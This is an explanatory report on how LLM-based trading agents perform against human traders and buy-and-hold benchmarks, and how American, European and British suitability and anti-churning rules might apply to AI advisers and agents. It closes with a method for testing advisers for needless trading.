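The second platform opened in June 2026, and the record runs to mid-August. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on the counting method, with about 100 active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures and checked the market at set intervals of 15 minutes to four hours. Most had practice accounts holding $10,000 of imaginary money, though a few users traded with real money.

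In the last four days of the record, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Only 15% of the agents active that week were ahead, against 53% of the humans. Barton and colleagues took the human sample from a leaderboard, which may favour better traders. But the agents used practice accounts, which improved their results because every order went through at the current price, the usual charges for holding a futures position did not apply, and the simulator was slower than the real exchange to close failing positions.

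### Settings, lists and liquidations

These agents' behavior depended more on the users' settings and the platform's design than on the model's own reasoning. Both platforms gave users five sliders, each from 1 to 5, to set how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. Users could also write a strategy in their own words.

On the second platform, each step up the risk slider raised leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) by an average of 0.425. Leverage did not visibly change with market volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by volatility, and the median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was almost six times as high in the most volatile group as in the least. The median position lost 0.11% in the least volatile group and 0.98% in the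 most volatile.

When a user's sliders and written strategy conflicted, the sliders limited what the strategy could do on the first platform, but on the second a strongly worded strategy could override the frequency slider. A user there who had asked for few trades might therefore get many. Owners on the first platform who used only the sliders did best, with 41% in profit, but there were just 87 of them, and they may have differed from other users in other ways.

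A list on the screen strongly influenced which contracts the agents traded. The second platform showed its agents nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in listed contracts, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The list might have contained the best opportunities, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which the agents saw, with the fourth-biggest, which they did not. The two are nearly alike as investments, yet agents picked the third 1.75 times as often. This is the clearest causal result in the study, and it resembles the Ontario experiment in which people put more of their trading into stocks on a "most traded" list. After agents entered contracts that had just risen sharply, the average return over the next four hours was slightly below zero.

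The heaviest losses came from liquidations, in which the exchange closes a leveraged position because losses have used up most of the money behind it. At a leverage of 5, a 20% price move in the wrong direction uses up all of it. Of the 6,400 positions, 205 were liquidated. Agents that followed momentum (buying what has recently risen) with the frequency slider at its highest setting held only about 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% for the other agents. Momentum agents at lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

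This pattern doesn't prove that frequency caused the losses, because users chose their own settings. Someone who wants a momentum strategy at top speed may also want to gamble in other ways.

Positions held for more than a day gained a median of 0.23%, while those closed within an hour lost 0.15%. Holding positions longer may explain part of that gap, but an agent with a stop-loss closes its bad trades quickly, so a loss can also be the reason a position was closed early.

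DXRG tried to make the agents more careful by having them work out, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but doing so did not change the size of their positions. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already set on an aggressive trade. A different prompt that encouraged restraint in general terms did better than the alternatives in one comparison, but the researchers treat that result as provisional because they have had to retract similar ones.

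Giving an agent a memory doesn't clearly solve the problem of starting afresh each time either. Agents that wrote more notes to themselves tended to have worse results. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

### What frequency costs

DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% on every swap of one currency for another. If a vault moves all its money each time, the share left after *n* swaps, before any gain or loss on the coins, is

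(1 − 0.023)ⁿ

After ten swaps, fees have taken about 21% of the money. Ten swaps is only five round trips, because buying a coin and selling it again takes two. At the average pace of four trades a day, a vault would make ten swaps in two and a half days.

Most trades probably moved only part of a vault. If each trade moved a tenth of the vault, the fee would be 0.23% of the vault per trade, and the fees on 86 trades would reduce the vault by about 18% in three weeks.

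The fee was unusually high, and Barton and colleagues say DXRG set it that way on purpose. Shares cost much less to trade, but trading them daily is still expensive. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the cost of a purchase and matching sale at 0.1% to 0.2%, and says this lowers the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. Those totals add up the daily cost over about 250 trading days. With compounding, an account that replaced all its holdings every day would lose about 22% to 40% of its value to these costs in a year.

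Most of the losses on the second platform came from the trades themselves rather than from fees. At a common rate of 0.055% per order, its agents lost $217,000 between early June and late July, and they would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Either they chose and timed their positions badly or they were unlucky.

### Against buy-and-hold

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful comparison of trading by models with simply holding the market. It covers 91 runs by six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The runs span three periods: most of 2026, when shares rose; 2022, when they fell; and 2020, when they crashed and recovered. The models were given prices and news for 56 large American companies and could hold shares in up to ten of them. They made decisions every fifth trading day, and each trade carried a realistic cost.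 They could leave their holdings unchanged by submitting an empty list of orders.

The table compares the models' average returns with those of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and of a mechanical rule that buys shares in a rising trend. The models' averages come from the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| Period | SPY | Lowest to highest model average | Trend rule |
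|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

The models look good in 2022, but mainly because they held so much cash. A portfolio that is half in cash loses about half as much when the market falls. To separate this from skill, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to the equation

return above cash = *α* + *β*₁ × market + *β*₂ × size + *β*₃ × growth + *β*₄ × momentum + error

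Each *β* measures how far the portfolio moved with the market or with a type of share, an exposure that an investor could get cheaply from funds. The remaining return is *α*, the part that stock-picking might explain. None of the 91 runs had an *α* statistically different from zero. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A single year is too short to rule out skill in any one run, but the average makes skill across the group unlikely.

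Individual trades were no better. Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The agents' real choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile of these random ones, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days. Removing the news headlines made no measurable difference to returns, although the agents were clearly more likely to buy stocks with good news.

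The agents' worst habit, which human investors share, was selling after prices fell and buying back late. At the market's peak in February 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares, and at its low in March they had 14%. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. When the market gained 10% from its low, an investor with 14% in shares gained about 1.4%, while one with 69% would have gained nearly 7%. Selling in the crash was a needless action for anyone with a long horizon, and waiting months to buy back was a missed action.

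The 56 companies are very large companies today, so selecting them for a 2020 test benefits from hindsight. The returns of the agents and the trend rule are therefore not a fair estimate of what a household could have earned. An investor who held all 56 in equal amounts would have gained 40.1% in 2020. The agents had the same advantage and mostly still fell behind SPY.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *When Agents Trade* that agents consistently beat buy-and-hold in live markets, but their own results do not support this. They ran four kinds of agent on five models each in August and September 2025. The agents made one decision a day on Tesla, BioMarin Pharmaceutical, bitcoin and ether. Of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset, 23 beat holding the asset, and 16 of those were for BioMarin, whose share price fell. Holding Tesla returned 46.9%, while the best agent made 40.8%.

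The scoring has problems too. Qian and colleagues multiply each day's price change by 1 for a buy, −1 for a sell and 0 for a hold, and do not deduct costs. A hold therefore earns nothing that day, even though they describe it as keeping the current position. An agent that bought Tesla once and then held it would score only one day's return.

Most models have done badly in public trading contests with real money. Four of the six in Nof1's first contest lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63% in a little over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Nof1 then ran four contests in American technology shares with eight models. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) found that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. In one contest, with the same prompt, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades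 and Qwen placed 1,418, or about one every three minutes over two weeks of trading days.

Those contests are short and noisy. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random starting point, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A leaderboard based on one run per model is therefore weak evidence of which model is best. The pattern across contests is more informative. ThinkAdvisor cites a blogger who tracked 11 of them and found that the median model made money in only two.

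Options give a similar result. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiveOption*, had eight models manage options alongside a shareholding through 2025, either to protect it against falls or to earn extra income from it. In 15 of 16 cases, the models earned less than the same shares would have earned without options. In seven of the eight protection cases the options reduced the largest fall, so some of the lost return paid for insurance a client might want. The trades in options that expire the same day are harder to defend. Three models made a small average profit on these, but all three profits disappeared when Luo and colleagues included a realistic spread.

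### An account that beat the market

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result, a 34.5% gain in a practice account between March and August 2026, when SPY gained 14.4%. The system held about ten stocks with strong recent gains. In its full design, one language model agent scores company news, another scores the economy, and fixed rules turn the scores into a portfolio.

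The account took much more risk than SPY to reach that result. At its worst, it was down 26.8% from its peak and needed a gain of about 37% to recover, while SPY's largest drop was 6.3%. Its return per unit of volatility was also lower than SPY's. These results come from a single account over less than six months.

More importantly, the return came from fixed rules, not from a language model. The system uses these rules when the model gives no usable reply, and the account ran on them throughout the period. Jia and colleagues later simulated the same months with the agents switched on, and the results were close to those of the rules alone. When they let the economic agent decide how much cash to hold, it chose 5% on nearly every date, and holding a constant 5% did about as well. The account is evidence that a concentrated momentum strategy did well in that spring's market.

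A later version of the system has two simple rules to prevent small changes in the rankings from turning into trades. A share has to rank in the top ten to enter the portfolio, but it can stay until it drops out of the top fifteen, so a holding that slips from ninth to twelfth place stays in the portfolio. The system also skips orders below a minimum size.

### Limits the model cannot override

A written instruction can change what an agent does. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its average share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, with a drop in all six comparisons. But prompts did not fully stop the models in *AlphaForgeBench* from reversing their trades, and calculating the risk of liquidation did not make DXRG's agents take smaller positions. A model may or may not follow an instruction on any given call, which matters a lot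 when there are hundreds of calls a day.

The alternative is to put the limit in the program that handles orders. Luo and colleagues' program accepts an option order only if its terms are valid, it stays within position limits and there is enough money to cover it. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. None of the exit rules they tested made the agents profitable. Such limits can also fail, as when a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during one 48-hour period.

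Academic designs rarely have these controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated 15 published trading agents and examined the code of seven. None of the seven enforced a loss limit outside the model, and none of the 15 papers described an emergency stop that bypassed the model. In a simulated market, a few hundred agents imitating the decisions of three language models caused some sudden crashes and worsened others. Hard limits combined with a faster way to react stopped this. Agents that share a model and see the same information can easily make the same trades at the same time. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same coin within one hour.

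Like Robinhood's dedicated accounts, these limits mostly guard against large losses, not needless trading. An automatic exit after a 2% loss can add trades, since the agent can buy again at its next check. Limiting activity would take other rules, such as a minimum holding period, a cap on yearly turnover or a requirement that the expected gain exceed the trading cost by some margin. The program could enforce the first two without the model's input. The third depends on a forecast of the gain, and an overconfident model's forecasts would easily meet it.

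Zhang and colleagues suggest a more thorough change, in which the model writes a trading strategy as code once and ordinary software then runs it. The same prices then always produce the same orders, and a person can read the rules and estimate their turnover before the software places any trades. The code could still call for daily trades, but the client could see that in advance.

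## Suitability rules and their reach

Developers can choose whether to cap an agent's turnover, but the law already limits how firms recommend trades to ordinary clients. American brokers must reasonably believe that the trades they recommend are not excessive when taken together. European advisers who recommend switching investments must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. These duties apply to firms that give regulated advice or manage clients' money, and the FCA does not count general-purpose chatbots among them.

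### American standards

Brokers who recommend investments to households must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019 and took effect in June 2020. The rule covers recommendations of trades, investment strategies and types of account. Brokers must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting their own interest first. They must also disclose their fees and conflicts of interest, and keep policies for managing those conflicts.

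The regulation's duty of care has three parts. The broker must understand a product well enough to believe it could suit at least some households. It must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given the risks, rewards and costs. It must also reasonably believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each trade looks sensible by itself.

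This structure comes from Rule 2111, an older rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. In its guidance, FINRA calls the three parts reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability. FINRA later proposed exempting recommendations covered by the SEC's regulation from Rule 2111, and the exemption took effect with the regulation in June 2020. The rule now matters mainly for customers the regulation doesn't cover, such as companies and pension funds.

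Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must serve the client's best interest throughout the relationship, and either avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. This duty usually applies to robo-advisers too.

| Who advises whom | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A broker recommends an investment to a household | Regulation Best Interest |
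| An investment adviser, such as a robo-adviser, advises a client | Fiduciary duty |
| A broker recommends an investment to a company or pension fund | FINRA Rule 2111 |
| A broker carries out an order that the customer chose alone | None of these |

The first two standards treat failures to act differently. Suppose a customer leaves $20,000 in cash at a brokerage for ten years. A broker who never agreed to monitor the account, and never recommended holding cash, has probably broken no rule by staying silent. An investment adviser with an ongoing relationship must monitor the account and should normally raise the matter.

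Advice to do nothing can also count as a recommendation. Rule 2111 explicitly covers advice to "hold" securities, so a broker who tells a client to keep an overpriced fund must be able to justify that advice. An assistant under these rules couldn't avoid responsibility by always recommending no change.

FINRA expects a broker to judge what suits a customer by considering the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. When Ross and Lo asked GPT-4o to choose portfolios, it relied mostly on stated risk tolerance. A model that did the same would be a weak basis for judging suitability.

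Under a best-interest standard, a broker may recommend a more expensive fund if some other feature makes it better for the customer. It would be much harder to defend a dominated product like the one in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, which had no other feature to make up for its charges.

### When trading becomes excessive

The third part of the duty of care addresses churning, in which a broker recommends trade after trade to generate commissions. Regulators use two main yardsticks to detect it. Suppose a broker recommends purchases worth $350,000 over a year in an account with an average value of $50,000, and the trades cost the customer $11,000:

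turnover = $350,000 ÷ $50,000 = 7

cost-to-equity ratio = $11,000 ÷ $50,000 = 22%

The broker has replaced the portfolio about seven times, and the customer's investments must earn 22% before she makes any money. When the period is less than a year, regulators scale the figures up to a full year, so purchases of $150,000 over five months in the same account would give an annual turnover of 7.2.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* treats a turnover of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a general sign of excessive trading. This customer's account exceeds both. These levels are not strict limits, and lower figures can also support a case. The notice also lists in-and-out trading as a sign, in which the broker sells holdings to buy others and soon sells those as well. FINRA must still prove that the broker recommended the trades and that they were excessive and unsuitable for this customer.

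The two yardsticks are closely related. If trading is the only cost, then

cost-to-equity ratio = turnover × cost per dollar bought

In the example, trading costs were about 3.1 cents per dollar of purchases. At that rate, a turnover of six would cost almost 19% a year, close to the other warning level, a cost-to-equity ratio of 20%. The two levels are far apart when trading costs are low. If a purchase and its matching sale together cost only 0.05%, as might be true of large American shares, a turnover of six would cost 0.3% a year, and the cost-to-equity ratio would not reach 20% until turnover reached 400.

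An account can have high turnover but low trading costs. Among the models that Carlin and colleagues asked to manage portfolios, the most active had an annual turnover of more than 11, even on the lower estimate, yet at 0.05% per round trip its trades would cost only about 0.6% of the account. A regulator that looked only at costs would miss a great deal of pointless trading in shares.

In options, by contrast, costs can reveal excessive trading sooner than turnover does. If the spread costs 5% of each purchase, a turnover of four uses up 20% of the account.

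Both levels are too high to catch ordinary overtrading. The average household in Barber and Odean's study had a turnover of 0.75, an eighth of FINRA's warning level, and still trailed the market. Suppose a broker persuades a client to replace a $100,000 portfolio three times a year, at a cost of 0.4% each time. Turnover is three and the annual cost is $1,200, or 1.2% of the portfolio, both below the warning levels. Each recommendation must still be in the client's best interest, but a regulator would have to challenge the reasons for each one.

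Customers keep this protection even if they approve every trade. To bring a case for excessive trading, FINRA used to have to prove that the broker controlled the customer's account, but the 2020 amendments removed that requirement. FINRA's notice quotes the SEC's view that a customer's knowledge or partial control "should not absolve the broker-dealer of its ultimate responsibility" for its recommendations. If an AI tool's suggestions counted as the broker's recommendations, the broker could not defend needless trades by pointing out that the customer had approved each one.

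### The European duty to justify a switch

In the European Union, the main law is MiFID II, a directive on investment services that has applied since January 2018. A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must learn about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and aims, including how much the client can afford to lose and how much risk they will tolerate. It may recommend only investments that fit this information. If it can't get the information it needs, or none of its products fits, it must not recommend anything.

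The detailed rules add a duty for switches, where a firm recommends selling one investment to buy another. The firm must collect information about both investments, compare the costs and benefits of the change, and be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater. A firm giving advice must also tell the client whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

Suppose a client has €40,000 in a fund that charges 0.6% a year, and an adviser recommends a similar fund that charges 0.5%. Switching costs €400 and would save her €40 a year, so she would need ten years to recover the cost. The switch fails the test if she plans to spend the money in five years. Switching to a fund that charged 0.2% would pass, because she would save €160 a year and recover the cost in two and a half years.

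The suitability guidelines of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, include non-financial benefits such as meeting a change in the client's needs or improving diversification. A switch out of shares in the client's employer could therefore satisfy the duty even if it did not raise the expected return. The guidelines do not normally treat trades that keep a passive portfolio in line with its index as switches, so the duty need not hinder a robo-adviser that routinely rebalances such a portfolio.

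ESMA also lets firms compare the expected returns of the old and new investments, and this is the rule's weak point because it relies on forecasts. Suppose the adviser claims that the second fund, despite saving only €40 in charges, will return two percentage points more each year. On paper, the switch now gains the client another €800 a year and pays for itself in about six months. That result depends on the forecast, and neither Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's simple question nor Wang's trading tests gave much reason to trust a model's forecasts. A firm could formally comply with the rule by using confidently stated forecasts that nobody later checks.

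The duty also doesn't cover some needless purchases. If a client invests new savings, there may be no switch to analyse, though the ordinary suitability test still applies. If the client chooses a trade without advice, the firm has lighter duties. For complex products, it must normally ask whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn the client if not. That check can show that a client doesn't understand options, but not whether buying one would serve any purpose.

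Another rule requires firms to consider, before recommending a product, whether an equivalent one could meet the client's needs, taking account of cost and complexity. An adviser who proposed a leveraged fund to a saver who only wanted to invest in the whole market would have to explain why an ordinary index fund wouldn't do.

Under MiFID II's detailed rules, a firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment. In May 2024, ESMA applied the same principle to newer tools in a statement on AI in retail investment services. ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI make them, and the statement also covers staff use of outside chatbots such as ChatGPT. ESMA also recommends careful testing and monitoring, since models can give false or outdated information in persuasive language.

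ESMA addressed its statement to investment firms. When a saver in Lisbon puts the same question directly to a chatbot, no investment firm is involved to compare the costs and benefits. In March 2025, ESMA warned the public not to rely only on AI tools when making investment decisions.

### British rules: individuals, outcomes and groups

Britain's suitability rules grew out of the same European law. The FCA has added a broader requirement, the Consumer Duty, under which firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, explains that firms must design products to meet customers' needs, know that those products offer fair value and help customers make properly informed decisions. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm.

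The Consumer Duty covers a broker's app design and customer communications as well as its advice, so it can apply to engagement practices that never recommend a particular investment. Pop-up messages in the FCA's experiment raised trading by 11%. A British broker using similar messages should be able to explain how they help its customers, even if none of them meets the legal definition of advice.

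The duty sets no numerical limit on trading, so it is flexible but harder to enforce. A regulator can calculate a turnover of seven from account records, but to show that an app's design caused poor outcomes, it must compare what customers did with what they would otherwise have done. Firms hold the data for that comparison, as Robinhood does for its agents.

Full advice reaches only about 9% of British consumers, according to Mills. To help more people, the FCA created targeted support, which lets authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. A firm might identify customers who have large sums in cash and no plan to spend them, and suggest moving part of the money into a diversified fund. Targeted support mainly addresses failures to act, such as leaving money in low-interest accounts, which Mills says hold £300 billion.

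A recommendation for a group can be wrong for some of its members. Someone with £20,000 in cash may owe nearly as much on credit cards, for example, and should usually clear that debt before investing. A firm can reduce such mistakes by defining its groups narrowly, but targeted support does not include the full review of a person's finances that a suitability assessment requires.

These rules are still changing. In December 2026, the FCA announced updated rules and guidance that it says will give firms confidence to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people (FCA's *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026)). More help could move idle savings into sensible investments, but could also produce more needless recommendations if firms measure success by how many customers act.

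### When a chatbot counts as an adviser

Under British law, whether a company needs authorisation depends on what it does, not on its technology. As Mills explains, a company needs FCA permission if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, in relation to a specified product and by way of business. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation.

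The content of a chatbot's reply therefore ought to matter. When GPT-5.2 told a 26-year-old to build an emergency fund and put long-term savings in broad index funds, it named no particular investment, and British law generally leaves that kind of generic advice unregulated. A stock pick, such as telling her to put $5,000 of her own savings into Nvidia, would look much more like a personal recommendation.

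The FCA nevertheless draws its line mainly by a tool's purpose. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, the regulator reaffirmed in August 2026 that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but that tools set up specifically to give financial advice probably would be. Two people could therefore get the same stock pick from the same underlying model, one through a general chatbot and the other through an investment app, and the suitability rules would protect only the app user.

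In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation through the official compensation scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms. More than a third thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output.

The survey had 666 respondents, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). If the sample was random, the 44% has a margin of error of about 4 points. A larger survey in April 2026 asked 5,026 consumers about someone who had used a general-purpose AI tool for advice on investment options. Only 40% correctly said that this person had no formal route to redress.

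A client who loses £2,000 because an authorised adviser recommended a needless switch can complain to the ombudsman, but she usually has no equivalent route if the recommendation came from a general-purpose chatbot. Mills notes that ordinary consumer law may help in some cases, but its effectiveness for harm caused by AI is uncertain.

### The case for moving the boundary

In July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose AI models outside its remit and finish within three to six months. The review would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how existing legal tests apply to them. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, leave the regulatory boundary where it is, or ask the government, which sets the boundary, to change it.

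Mills is concerned mainly because chatbots now shape decisions that advisers used to influence, without having the same duties, and because regulated firms complain that they cannot offer equally personal help. The regulatory gap would become more serious if chatbot providers began earning referral fees or charging companies for prominent placement while staying outside the rules that restrain commissioned salespeople.

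Trade bodies and lawyers broadly welcomed the proposal. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and advisers, on the need for a level playing field. PIMFA's members compete with chatbots, so they have a commercial interest in equal treatment. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural tools to advisers, argued that firms will need "auditable suitability logic" once AI begins to act for clients. An auditor could then see which facts about a client led to a trade.

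Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes that current law excludes chatbots. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) describes how he asked several widely available models for specific financial advice to test the FCA's view. He acknowledges real legal complications but argues that the regulator's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". His objection has some force under a system that regulates activities. If a company's service gives someone a personal recommendation to buy a particular fund, it is not obvious why its ability to do unrelated tasks should matter.

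A practical argument against full regulation is that providers might respond by making their chatbots refuse every question about investing. Choukhmane and colleagues found that recent models mostly give savers plain, sensible advice, and many of those savers would never pay an adviser. Refusals would protect people from bad stock picks but also leave more money idle. A rule aimed at named products and repeated trading advice would do less damage than one that covered every conversation about money, though providers would have to detect when the rule applied.

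Mills sees a possible benefit in loosening the rules for regulated firms too. If models become reliable enough, the FCA could let firms use AI to offer more personalised help than targeted support now allows. A bank's chatbot could then consider a customer's credit card debt before suggesting a fund, and the bank would remain responsible for the suggestion.

### Britain's response

The FCA's first response to the review emphasised its existing approach, based on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for their areas. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work.

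Rusu also asked providers of general-purpose AI for clear and consistent disclaimers on financial information and advice. Her aim was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026). Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, stressed that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported.

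Disclaimers may correct the belief that a regulator backs a chatbot's answer, but they are unlikely to improve the answer. Nearly all the replies in Winder and colleagues' study carried a disclaimer, yet the portfolios were costly and concentrated. A useful disclaimer would have to make people check the advice before acting on it. The FCA set no deadline for its request, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

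The FCA took a firmer line on agents in November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice, payment services and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move from giving information to starting transactions or making investment decisions.

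Calling a company a technology provider does not exempt it from needing authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that some agents will need authorisation at launch and others may need it later. The FCA says it can act against companies that offer regulated services without permission. Financial firms remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others.

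Existing law applies to AI agents, but continuous trading makes it harder to apply. Mills describes a range of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. When the customer is closer to an observer, one consent may cover thousands of small decisions, and losses may build up before the customer notices. A customer who agrees in January to let an agent "look for opportunities" has not judged whether its 300th trade in June is worth the cost. Requiring the firm to review turnover and costs at set intervals would address this better than asking the customer to accept longer terms at the start.

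### Whether hosting an agent is advice

Robinhood's agents raise a similar question in the United States. According to Roberts, the company considers an agent's suggestions and trades to be like something a customer learned from the internet or a friend. If that is right, they are not Robinhood's recommendations, and Regulation Best Interest does not limit how often the agent trades. Roberts says the legal liability is unclear.

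A customer's order limits would not fill the gap. An agent with $500 that buys $50 of shares on each of the year's 252 trading days, selling older holdings to pay for them, has an annual turnover of about 25, four times the level at which FINRA would suspect a human broker of churning.

Robinhood has a reasonable argument when a customer gives a precise instruction. If she tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, the agent is little more than a new way to place an order. The same is true if she chooses an outside model, connects it herself and asks it to carry out her own strategy. Brokers have long carried out customers' ideas without taking responsibility for them, and customers would lose a cheap service if every order required a suitability assessment.

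The argument weakens as the customer leaves more of the decision to the software. A customer who asks an agent to find opportunities overnight has not chosen the resulting investments. Robinhood also selects the available models, runs them inside its app and earns money when they trade, whereas a friend who suggests a share isn't usually paid when the order goes through.

American regulators look at the facts and circumstances of each case to decide whether something is a recommendation, according to FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111. A broker's communication is more likely to count as one when it is tailored to a particular customer and encourages a particular trade. An agent that reads the customer's holdings and proposes an order does both. It is unresolved whether the proposal should be attributed to the broker that hosts the model, the company that built it or the customer who gave it instructions.

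A second American rule may apply if an agent can trade without approval. A broker that exercises continuing discretion to choose investments for a household's account without consulting the customer generally has to register as an investment adviser and accept a fiduciary duty. Under Robinhood's view, this rule would not apply because the customer has delegated decisions to a tool, not to Robinhood. A court or regulator could reasonably disagree if it found that Robinhood's design largely determined what the tool did.

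The companies that build the models could also face questions about whether they are investment advisers. American law defines an investment adviser broadly, as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that this definition excludes publishers of genuine newsletters whose advice is impersonal. A chatbot that gives everyone the same explanation of index funds resembles such a newsletter, but the comparison is much weaker for a paid service that reads a user's accounts and recommends what to sell.

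### The proposal that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive technology in their dealings with investors, not just their recommendations. The rule defined this technology to include any algorithm or model that predicted, guided or optimised investment-related behaviour, so it could have applied to notifications as well as to chatbots and robo-advisers.

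The firm would first have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account. If using the technology put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, because disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

A broker's app might learn which messages lead customers to trade. If it finds that one customer tends to buy options after an alert about a falling share, it might send her more of these alerts. If no alert recommends a purchase, the broker can argue that Regulation Best Interest does not apply. Under the 2023 proposal, the broker would have had to check whether it had trained the app to increase its own revenue, and change the app if the app put that revenue ahead of her interests.

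The proposal's breadth was also its main weakness. Critics pointed out that the definition could cover spreadsheets and simple calculators, and that firms might abandon useful tools because testing them all would cost too much. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, and opponents argued that Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty already dealt with serious conflicts. That argument is sound for personal recommendations but less persuasive for features that prompt customers to trade without recommending anything.

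The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act in these areas. The withdrawal left existing duties in place. Brokers still may not use AI to recommend excessive trades to households, but no specific federal rule requires them to remove conflicts of interest from every model that influences those households.

Even the withdrawn rule would have missed needless trades caused by an adviser's sincere beliefs or a model's training text rather than by a conflict of interest. The European duty to compare the costs and benefits of each switch is more useful against such trades, if someone checks the forecasts behind the comparison.

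## How to test an adviser for restraint

European firms must show that switching a client's investments is worth the cost, and anyone can hold an AI adviser to the same standard. The tester writes cases in which simple arithmetic or the client's own plan settles the right answer, puts them to the adviser, and counts how often it acts needlessly or fails to act when it should. This takes a spreadsheet and a few hundred questions. The tester can then repeat questions, play a pushy client, and run a trial with real accounts to test what single questions can't.

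### Cases that differ in one fact

Each pair of cases describes the same client twice, with one fact altered so that changing the portfolio benefits the client in the first version but not in the second. An adviser that always recommends a change, or never does, will get half the cases wrong. To do better, an adviser has to respond to the fact that differs.

| The client | A change pays if | No change pays if |
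|---|---|---|
| Has $20,000 in savings beyond her emergency reserve | She will need it in 30 years | She will need it next spring for a house |
| Has $5,000 in spare savings earning 4% and owes $5,000 | The debt costs 20% a year | The debt costs 1% a year |
| Will hold a $100,000 fund for five more years, and can switch to an equivalent one charging 0.1% for a one-off $400 | Her fund charges 1.5% | Her fund charges 0.15% |
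| Wants 60% in shares and rebalances when she is 5 points off | Shares have reached 69% | Shares have reached 62% |
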